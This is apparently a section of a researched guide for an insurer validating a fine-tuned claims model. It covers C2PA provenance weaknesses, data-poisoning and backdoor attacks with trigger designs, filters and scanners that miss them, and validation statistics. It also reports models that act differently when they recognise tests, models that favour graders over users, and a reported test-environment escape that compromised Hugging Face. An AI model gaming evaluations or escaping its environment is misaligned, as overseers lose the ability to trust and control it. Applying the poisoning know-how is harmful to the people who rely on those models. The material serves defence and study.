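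Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) presented the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. They also examined the specifications, tested several validators, and reviewed the conformance programme through which C2PA certifies products. They concluded that C2PA achieves neither of the two security goals it claims, nor any of three others they consider essential.

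| Goal | Who set it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Validators detect changes to the claim | C2PA | A thief can sign false claims with a revoked certificate, and validators may accept them |
| Validators detect changes to the protected parts of the file | C2PA | The same |
| Camera and validator agree on the timestamp | The researchers | Someone can replace the timestamp without detection |
| Validators agree with one another | The researchers | One calls an image valid and another calls it invalid |
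| Validators detect any change to the file | The researchers | The signer can leave parts of the file unprotected |

The formal analysis in *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional* (2025) used a program called CPSA, which takes a description of a protocol, a set of assumptions and part of a run. When CPSA finishes, it has provably listed every essentially different way the protocol's participants could have interacted. The researchers can therefore take a run in which a validator has accepted a photo and check whether the camera and the validator could have had different data.

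The researchers found that someone can remove the timestamp and attach another. An outside timestamp authority signs the camera's signature together with the current time, but nothing the camera signs refers to that timestamp. Suppose a claimant photographed a dent in January, bought insurance in February and attached a March timestamp. The photo would seem to show damage from after the policy began, unless something else in the file revealed the real date. The researchers suggest including signed time information among the assertions, where replacing the timestamp later would not affect it.

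The formal result was more favourable for the rest of the claim. The same team wrote in its announcement of a February talk, UMBC's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), that cameras and validators agree on the assertions and that C2PA achieves its limited goal of making changes to them evident. By April, the team concluded that C2PA fails this goal too. The difference seems to come mainly from how they treat stolen keys. C2PA makes it optional to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, and Golaszewski and colleagues count this as a violation of all five goals. An attacker without a stolen or misused key would still find it hard to alter the assertions unnoticed.

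Signing keys do get misused. After a photographer showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the image's signature as valid. Another certified validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA made checking for revocation optional to protect privacy, because a validator that looks up a certificate online reveals which one it is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators would reveal much less by downloading a whole list of revoked certificates, but C2PA forbids using such lists.

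The unprotected parts of a file also serve a legitimate purpose by letting people remove private details such as their location. But the researchers changed the location in a photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified validator displayed the false location without a warning. Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, reported in October that every verification tool he could find still failed to detect an abuse of this feature. He wants the specification to define which parts of each file format a signer may exclude.

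Golaszewski and colleagues also found that files can stop passing validation over time, which is a problem for anyone who keeps them for years. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial of C2PA passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. C2PA's product certification offers little reassurance because it relies largely on what companies report about their own products and does not examine the source code.

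C2PA does not seem to have published a reply. Version 2.3 of its specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the changes the team suggested. But the researchers say that version 2.4, from April, addresses none of their remaining concerns. They call C2PA a promising idea that nobody should yet rely on for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures. Insurance claims carry similar risks. The insurer could respond to a failed check by asking for the original file or sending an adjuster, but it shouldn't pay a claim just because the photo has valid credentials.

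## What poisoning experiments show about the limits of provenance

A hash or signature reveals only changes made after it was computed, so how well it protects against poisoning depends on when the data is poisoned. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied this timing in the huge public datasets that many AI developers use.

### Expired domains and timed edits

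Many image datasets are too large, or raise too many legal problems, to distribute as files. The maintainer instead publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a website's owner later lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different data. In the ten datasets they examined, $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images. For LAION-400M and COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%.

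The researchers bought a few expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also looked for signs of real attacks of this kind and found none.

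Their other attack, frontrunning, exploits datasets that copy a website at known times. Volunteers remove most vandalism from Wikipedia quickly, but AI developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month in a predictable order. Someone who edits an article just before it is copied gets the edit into the snapshot, even if a volunteer deletes it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without editing anything, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way if nobody blocked the account. Broad web crawls now create more exposure to poisoning than Wikipedia does. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training corpus.

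The NSA and its partner agencies responded to this research in their May 2025 guidance, mostly by adopting the defences that Carlini and colleagues had proposed:

| What the attacker does | Does a hash catch it? | What the agencies advise |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces an image after the maintainer lists it | Yes, if the maintainer hashed the original image | Maintainers publish a hash for each item and recheck the data periodically. Users discard anything that doesn't match |
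| Edits an article just before a snapshot | No, because the hash covers the edited article | Take snapshots in random order, or hold them for review before release |
| Publishes a malicious page before a crawler's first visit | No, because no trusted earlier version exists | Trust an item only if it appears on many sites. Avoid web crawls without the resources to check them |

Hash checks can exclude a lot of usable web data. Carlini and colleagues tried them on a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A user who followed the agencies' advice would discard the other 1.8 million, though websites had probably only resized or recompressed many of them. The insurer doesn't have this problem because its 40,000 documents arrive as fixed files, so it can require an exact match.

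Delays help against edits that people can recognise as vandalism. Carlini and colleagues estimated that holding Wikipedia's snapshots for a day, instead of five minutes, would raise the share of malicious edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. A delay is much less useful against forged insurance claims, because nobody is reading and correcting the archive.

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, a team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. Such a requirement would make large models hard to poison.

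Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of them on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They trained the other 36, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, on half or twice as many tokens per parameter to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean data.

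Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. These documents paired a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, with gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

To measure success, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the trigger. They then compared the results by perplexity, a measure of how hard each token is to predict. A perplexity of 50 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly deteriorated.

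The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no noticeable protection.

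Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made an existing model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

The experiment doesn't show whether the pattern continues above 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had more trouble planting backdoors that insert flaws in code or bypass safeguards. More training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor. In a small follow-up on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, 100 corrective examples cut the attack's success rate below 30%, but the team knew which behaviour to correct, which a real defender usually wouldn't.

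Souly and colleagues also left open whether such a backdoor would survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that some do. After clean follow-up training, a 4-billion-parameter agent had 32 attempts at each case. It still carried out the attacker's action at least once in 92.7% of cases when the trigger was an ordinary phrase, and in 10.5% when it was a rare one. However, the researchers had poisoned about 100 million tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), some 240 times as many as in the 250-document attack, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for a lasting backdoor.

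### Counts, percentages and the insurer's archive

If a standard allowed up to 0.1% of training documents to come from unidentified sources, the insurer could accept 40 such documents and a developer with a billion documents could accept a million. The allowance grows with the dataset, but the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs may hardly change. A standard should therefore limit the number of documents without a known source, or require a source for each one. Attack budgets in testing should also be set as a number of documents, because poisoning 1% of the data means 400 documents for the insurer and 10 million for the large developer.

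The near-constant count also undermines the agencies' recommendation to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model forgets them. The agencies say this works if the poisoned samples are few, but Souly and colleagues found that a few were enough to plant a backdoor even when clean data vastly outnumbered them. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo with the German backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

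In another experiment, they fine-tuned one of Meta's models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. They fitted this formula to the results, where n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to the formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and only about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the finding that dataset size has little effect.

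These experiments do not show that 250 forged claims, or 50, would compromise the insurer's model. The 250-document result comes from models trained from scratch on general text, whereas the insurer adapts a finished model. The fine-tuning results are closer to the insurer's case, but those models learned to change language or obey harmful requests, while the insurer's model learns to choose between two queues. The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the weights. Across the rates the team tried on GPT-3.5-turbo, 80% success required between 20 and 90 poisoned examples.

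The attackers in these experiments could also write the question and the answer. A dishonest clinic can forge a claim, but an adjuster decides its label, so the clinic would have to submit claims that adjusters label the way it wants. That might take many more documents. A dishonest employee of the broker could change the labels directly, which would be much easier.

For some attacks, the percentage does matter. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used innocent-looking training answers to give models a hidden preference, for instance for the United Kingdom. In their dataset-size tests, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An attacker of this kind would need a large share of the insurer's archive. The defunct broker supplied 22.5% of it (9,000 of the 40,000 documents). The insurer should therefore know both the number and share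 of documents each supplier contributed.

### How well filters find poisoned data

The agencies recommend anomaly detection and filtering before every training run, although they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor". Thiergart and colleagues require screening but have similar doubts about it.

Filters can work very well against careless attackers. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard program for removing low-quality text caught every poisoned document, but the researchers had made no effort to hide them. Draganov and colleagues tested two filters, one that looked for unusual word frequencies and one that used a language model as a judge, on a well-known backdoor dataset whose trigger was an odd word. Both caught 100% of the poisoned examples, with false-alarm rates of 0% and 6%.

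The same filters failed against Draganov and colleagues' own attack. The word-frequency filter caught between 4.1% and 5.1% of the poisoned examples and flagged 3.6% of clean ones. The language-model judge caught at most 1.2% and flagged 7.8% of clean ones, so an example it flagged was less likely to be poisoned than one picked at random. Even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, it caught no more than 5.8%. They didn't formally test whether human reviewers would do better. Their attack has so far worked only in datasets of short answers.

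Other tests used smaller amounts of poison, closer to what the insurer might face. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried to detect them with three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. Most setups found none of the poison. The best one missed most of it and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding all the poison without false alarms.

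A cruder approach is to discard the examples that are hardest for a model to learn, on the theory that poison is harder to learn than clean data. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), researchers discarded half of a 10,000-example dataset this way and removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half the data at random would have removed.

The insurer should still run simple filters, since they catch clumsy attacks and ordinary errors. But a clean result does little to rule out a careful forger, especially one whose claims look like everyone else's.

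### Scanning the finished model

An organisation can also look for a backdoor after training. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner prompts a model to repeat training examples it has memorised, then searches them for phrases that change the model's behaviour. It needs neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model, so the insurer could use this approach on the weights it downloaded.

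*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is promising, but the sample of clean models is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18.

Backdoors without a fixed trigger phrase are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic assumption on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs related to the backdoor. The scanner would probably recover the name of an invented garage more easily than a trigger such as "any claim about storm damage to a boat".

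Other methods compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. The insurer has both versions, so it could use these methods to look for poisoning from the claims archive. They wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model it downloaded.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read one-page summaries of such weight changes. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. If one update in 1,000 contained a backdoor, these rates would give about 26 false alarms for every real detection. When the language model's instructions described the backdoor's behaviour as intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47. An insurer that used such a tool shouldn't let the engineer who trained a model write the description of its intended behaviour.

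Harmless differences in training can also look like tampering. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) detected every backdoor in its tests, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six. For one model family, they had only one clean model to set the threshold. A scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labeled all three backdoored models correctly, but it also marked all five clean ones as "suspicious".

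### What a certificate would have to say

The agencies suggest that suppliers certify their data as free from "known compromised data". This would do little against most of these attacks, because a supplier can sign the certificate without looking for any. Checking would also require a list of such data, and the agencies don't point to one.

The agencies ask more of dataset curators, who should certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it. The filtering results suggest that no one can certify this reliably. A curator could run every filter that Draganov and colleagues tried, find almost nothing, and certify a poisoned dataset in good faith.

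A certificate is more useful after someone has discovered a problem. If the police identify a clinic's forged claims, the broker can no longer truthfully certify an archive that contains them. But the insurer may have bought that archive a year earlier, and its old certificate won't change. The insurer's contract should therefore require the broker to report later discoveries and identify the affected documents by their hashes.

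The broker could show how well its filters work by planting 100 forged claims in a copy of the archive and reporting how many of them the filters caught and how many genuine claims they flagged. If the filters caught 95, the insurer would know that they catch most forgeries like the planted ones, but forgeries made in a different way might still get past them.

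## How models are validated before and after release

No filter or scanner can prove that the insurer's 40,000 documents, or the model it fine-tuned on them, are free of tampering. The insurer can still test the finished model on claims like those it will receive, and use the results to decide whether and how to deploy it.

### Where the steps come from

At the end of July 2026, NIST had only an outline of its general standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the second of its two "zero drafts". NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) uses "evaluation" as the general term. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one method among many. Interviewing adjusters about the model's mistakes could therefore be part of a validation without being a test. NIST left out detailed methods because they are changing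 too fast to standardise.

The first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 is meant to make automated benchmark evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. In these evaluations, a program gives a language model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes how to measure the performance of classifiers, which are models that assign each input to a category. The ISO/IEC 42119 series adapts established software testing methods to AI systems.

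US bank regulators also advise banks on validating models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, they and a third regulator replaced it with SR 26-2, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but covers other AI models. A bank could use it for a small classifier trained to sort loan applications, but a language model fine-tuned for the same job would probably fall outside its scope. The guidance is not binding, and according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

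The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. It, too, sets no enforceable requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Neither document applies to an insurer, but ours can borrow from both.

| Step | What the insurer does | Most useful documents |
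|---|---|---|
| State the intended use | Says which claims the model may sort | SR 26-2, TEVV outline |
| Choose measures | Decides how to count mistakes | TS 4213, TEVV outline |
| Separate the test data | Keeps some claims out of training | TS 4213, SR 26-2 |
| Test | Runs those claims through the whole system | AI 800-2, 42119 series |
| Quantify uncertainty | Works out how far chance could explain the result | TS 4213, NIST AI 800-3 |
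| Get an independent challenge | Asks someone else to find fault with the evidence | SR 26-2, TEVV outline |
| Limit the use | Restricts the model to what the evidence supports | SR 26-2, OCC framework |
| Repeat | Tests again after changes and at intervals | SR 26-2, TEVV outline |

### Stating the use and choosing the measures

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) recommends beginning with a clear statement of purpose. The insurer might write that the model sorts car and household claims below $5,000 into those to pay quickly and those to investigate. The OCC framework suggests also writing down what a system is not for, which data it may use, and when a person should review or suspend it.

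The statement matters because validation, unlike verification, depends on the user's circumstances. NIST points out that customers know their needs but lack the developer's technical knowledge of the model, and that the developer may not know how they will use it. The publisher of the open-weight model therefore can't validate it for the insurer, however many tests it has run.

Next, the insurer needs measures that match the purpose. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test claims are fraudulent. The model sends 80 claims to investigators, and 40 of those turn out to be fraudulent:

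| | Sent to investigation | Sent to quick payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 40 | 10 |
| Honest claims | 40 | 910 |

The model is right about 950 of the 1,000 claims, so its accuracy is 95%. Because fraud is rare, a program that paid every claim without checking it would also be right about 950, so accuracy can't be used to tell the two apart.

Two other standard measures are recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of fraudulent claims that the model catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The program that pays everything catches none, so its recall is zero. *Precision* is the share of claims sent to investigators that are fraudulent, here 40 of 80, or 50%.

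Which errors matter more depends on their cost. If a missed fraud costs $5,000 and an unnecessary investigation costs $200, the model's errors on these claims cost $58,000, compared with $250,000 if the insurer paid every claim. TS 4213 can help the insurer calculate and report such measures consistently, but the insurer still has to decide how much error it can afford.

The insurer also needs reliable answers to score the model against. The adjusters' labels may be wrong about fraud, so investigators should re-examine at least the test claims.

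### Keeping the test separate

A model can memorise its training examples, so the insurer has to test it on claims it hasn't seen. SR 26-2 mentions both out-of-sample testing, on data kept out of development, and out-of-time testing, on data from a different period. The insurer has an archive covering 2019 to 2024, so the insurer could train the model on claims from before 2024 and test it on those from 2024. This is closer to real use than a random split because the model will always be used on claims from after its training.

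Test data can leak into training even after a careful split. One garage may have submitted the same invoice with a new date, or one accident may have produced five nearly identical claims. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test claims are near-copies of training claims, and the model gets all of those right but only 85% of the rest. Its measured accuracy will be 88%, and the problem won't be visible from that figure. Comparing hashes finds only exact copies. The insurer can deal with near-copies as well by putting all claims from the same accident on the same side of the split. If the insurer wants to know how the model handles garages it hasn't seen, it could also keep all claims from each garage together.

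A test set also becomes less reliable when developers use it repeatedly to choose between versions of a model. Suppose the insurer trains 20 versions of its model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 200 claims. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best version will typically score about 94% by luck. The insurer should choose a version using one set of claims, then measure its accuracy on another set that nobody has used.

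Public benchmarks have a worse version of this problem, because their questions are online and can end up in a model's training data. An insurer that picks an open-weight model by its benchmark scores can't easily tell whether those scores reflect ability or memorization. NIST's AITE programme tests models on blind data to prevent this, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme will initially focus on large models that process both images and text. Such a model could read scanned claims, but a good score on NIST's blind data would be little evidence that it can detect insurance fraud.

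### Running the test

The insurer should test the whole system as it will run in practice. Real claims arrive as scans, and separate software turns them into text before the model sees them. If the testers use clean typed text, they won't find out what happens when that software reads $720 as $7,200. NIST similarly warns in the TEVV outline that if an organisation defines system security as the security of the model alone, it will leave out the infrastructure and its results won't describe the security of the system.

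Small choices in the test, such as the wording of the instructions or how much randomness the model uses in its answers, can change a language model's score. To make the result reproducible, one of the aims of AI 800-2, the insurer should record these choices, the model's version and the scoring rule. In the TEVV outline, NIST also wants evaluators to report what they could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and why they chose their methods.

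A best-practice document on benchmarking from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-teaming and tests of agents. For agents, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, among other documents, because an agent's results also depend on the software around the model and the setup of its test environment. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on whether agents are reliable. Reliability differs from average success. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time will complete it five times in a row only 59% of the time, if the attempts are independent. An insurer that uses a model to route claims could do a similar check by running the same claim several times to see whether it always goes to the same queue.

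### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the insurer picks 300 fraudulent claims at random, and the model sends every one of them to an investigator. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the model misses a share *p* of such claims, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

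For 300 tests, this gives 0.99%. If the true miss rate were any higher, a perfect result would happen less than 5% of the time. A shortcut is 3/*n*, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Three hundred tests without a miss support only the conclusion that the miss rate is below about 1%. If the insurer receives 2,000 fraudulent claims a year, the model could still approve about 20 of them. A single miss in the 300 tests would raise that upper bound to about 1.6%.

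All 300 claims have to be fraudulent. If the insurer instead took 300 claims at random and 5% were fraudulent, only 15 would test whether the model catches fraud. Catching all 15 would support only the weak claim that the miss rate is below 18%.

The tests also have to be independent. If the insurer made ten versions of each of 30 claims, and the model always treated all ten alike, the insurer would effectively have 30 tests and a bound of 9.5%. Running one claim many times creates the same problem, because some claims are harder than others.

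NIST AI 800-3 proposes using generalised linear mixed models to analyse language-model benchmark results. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. NIST tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method also estimates generalised accuracy, NIST's term for how well a language model would do on the wider range of questions that a benchmark is supposed to represent. This is closer to what a buyer needs to know than the language model's score on one set of questions.

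These calculations don't cover inputs that an attacker chooses, because the bound limits how often the model fails only on claims drawn in the same way as the test claims. Suppose the model has a backdoor triggered by the name of an invented garage, and that name appears in one ordinary claim in a million. A random test of 300 claims would miss the backdoor 99.97% of the time, but a fraudster who knew the name could use it successfully every time. Even three million random tests without a failure would show only that such claims are rarer than about one in a million, which wouldn't stop a fraudster from submitting one. The insurer therefore needs separate tests in which people deliberately try to make the model fail.

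### Models that recognise a test

The bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way during the test and afterwards, which developers of the most capable models can no longer take for granted. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's testing, describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its work with OpenAI has shown that this awareness affects models' behaviour. The same collaboration found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for.

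Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why outsiders should not test only the final version of a model shortly before release. First, if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind only make evaluators more confident in a wrong result. Second, a model may do harm inside the company developing it long before the final version is tested. Apollo's example is an incident in which OpenAI models reportedly escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face's platform. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it. Third, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.

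The insurer's model only picks one of two queues, so there is much less reason to suspect it of hiding anything. But test claims can differ from live ones in ways that affect any model, for instance if the testers typed them all in the same format. A simple precaution is to run the model on live claims for a month while adjusters make all the decisions, then compare its choices with theirs.

### Who challenges the result

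Because the team that built a model wants it to pass, bank regulators call for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective people who can get the model changed. The Federal Reserve wrote in 2011 that this challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The 2026 guidance calls for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes.

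However, the new guidance says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank is organised. This is sensible for a small bank, which may not have enough specialists for a separate department. It also makes a weak arrangement easier to defend, because it is much easier for an outsider to see whether validators report to the head of the project than whether they were rigorous. The regulators warn about conflicting incentives between developers and validators. If a bank's internal auditors are involved, they generally check whether the validation process works and do not repeat the validation itself.

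AI companies have begun to bring in outside evaluators. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, was receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic likens the team to examiners who work inside large banks. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

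Those redactions can be extensive. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep back information that could help other developers move faster. METR still had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

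METR also used its access to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but argued that the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. A reviewer without access to internal data would have found it hard to make that case.

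OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo has six people at the company for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls. Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Apollo negotiated the right to explain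 publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

A bank's validators may have the standing to get a model changed, but they usually work for the bank, and the public rarely sees their findings. The embedded evaluators can tell the public what they think, but the company decides what they may see and publish, and their influence seems to come mostly from publication. Bank examiners have an advantage over both groups because they work for a regulator and the bank can't end their contract.

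The insurer could combine some of these strengths at modest cost by hiring an outside reviewer, giving that reviewer the test claims and the model, and requiring a named executive outside the project to approve deployment. The contract should let the reviewer report anything the project team refused to show.

### Setting limits on use

An organization can approve a model for some uses and not others. If the test contained 900 car claims and only 12 flood claims, the insurer could use the model for car claims and leave flood claims to adjusters. SR 26-2 also allows a bank to use a model before validating it in urgent cases. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

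The OCC suggests basing the strength of controls on what could happen if a system fails, regardless of how technically sophisticated it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The insurer's $5,000 ceiling follows the same principle by limiting the loss from each missed claim. With a miss rate below 1% and 2,000 fraudulent claims a year, missed fraud would cost the insurer at most about $100,000. That figure holds only for ordinary fraud, because someone with a reliable way past the model could submit many claims just under the ceiling. A daily limit on automatic payments would contain that loss better.

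People also tend to use models beyond their original limits. If the model does well on car claims, a manager may want to try it on medical ones. SR 26-2 recommends reviewing the existing controls and considering further analysis before extending a model beyond its original purpose.

### Testing again

NIST describes evaluation results as "time-bound", especially for AI, because a system's environment changes and some systems keep learning. Suppose the insurer later allows the model to handle floods, and it gets 95% of car claims and 70% of flood claims right. When floods make up 5% of claims, its overall accuracy is about 94%. If a wet winter raises that share to 40%, its accuracy falls to 85%, although nobody has changed the model. The insurer should therefore track the mix of claims and the results for each type, as well as the average.

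Deliberate changes call for new tests too. Retraining creates a different model, and so does switching to a new version of the downloaded weights. An update to the software that reads the scans changes the model's input. The insurer can run the same set of claims after every change, provided it replaces them from time to time so that its developers don't tune the model to them. The OCC framework allows the frequency and independence of checks to vary with how fast a system changes and how much it relies on models that a supplier keeps updating.

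SR 26-2 also recommends comparing a model's outputs with what actually happened. This is difficult for the insurer because it learns whether a claim was fraudulent only when the model sends the claim to an investigator. Nobody looks again at claims sent to quick payment, so the insurer never learns of the frauds the model missed, and its records could show excellent results while losses grew.

The insurer can correct this by sending a random sample of quick-payment claims to investigators anyway. If the model approves 10,000 claims a month and investigators check 200 of them without finding fraud, the 95% upper bound on the share of fraud among the approved claims is about 1.5%, or 150 claims a month. After three such months, the bound falls to about 0.5% if neither the model nor the claims have changed.

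## How resistance to altered inputs is measured

Testers measure how a model handles deliberately altered inputs by specifying how much an attacker may change an input and then looking for the worst change within that limit.

The best-developed tests are for image classifiers, so suppose the insurer adds a second model that labels damaged cars "repairable" or "write-off" from photographs. A fraudster whose car has a small dent would want it labelled "write-off" because the payout is larger.

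### The attacker's limit and robust accuracy

A computer usually stores a colour photo as numbers from 0 to 255, which give the red, green and blue in each pixel. Testers rescale them to run from 0 to 1 and call the attacker's limit ε (epsilon). They mostly measure changes in one of two ways:

- Under an ℓ∞ limit, no number may change by more than ε. If ε is 8/255, the fraudster may change every number in the photo, but each by at most 8 levels out of 255.
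- Under an ℓ2 limit, all the changes share one budget. Testers square each change, add up the squares and take the square root, and the result may not exceed ε. A budget of 1.0 is enough to change one number by 255 levels or 1,000 numbers by 8 levels each.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit. For a classifier f and n test photos, where photo xᵢ has the correct label yᵢ:

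robust accuracy = (1/n) × (number of photos for which f(z) = yᵢ for every z within ε of xᵢ)

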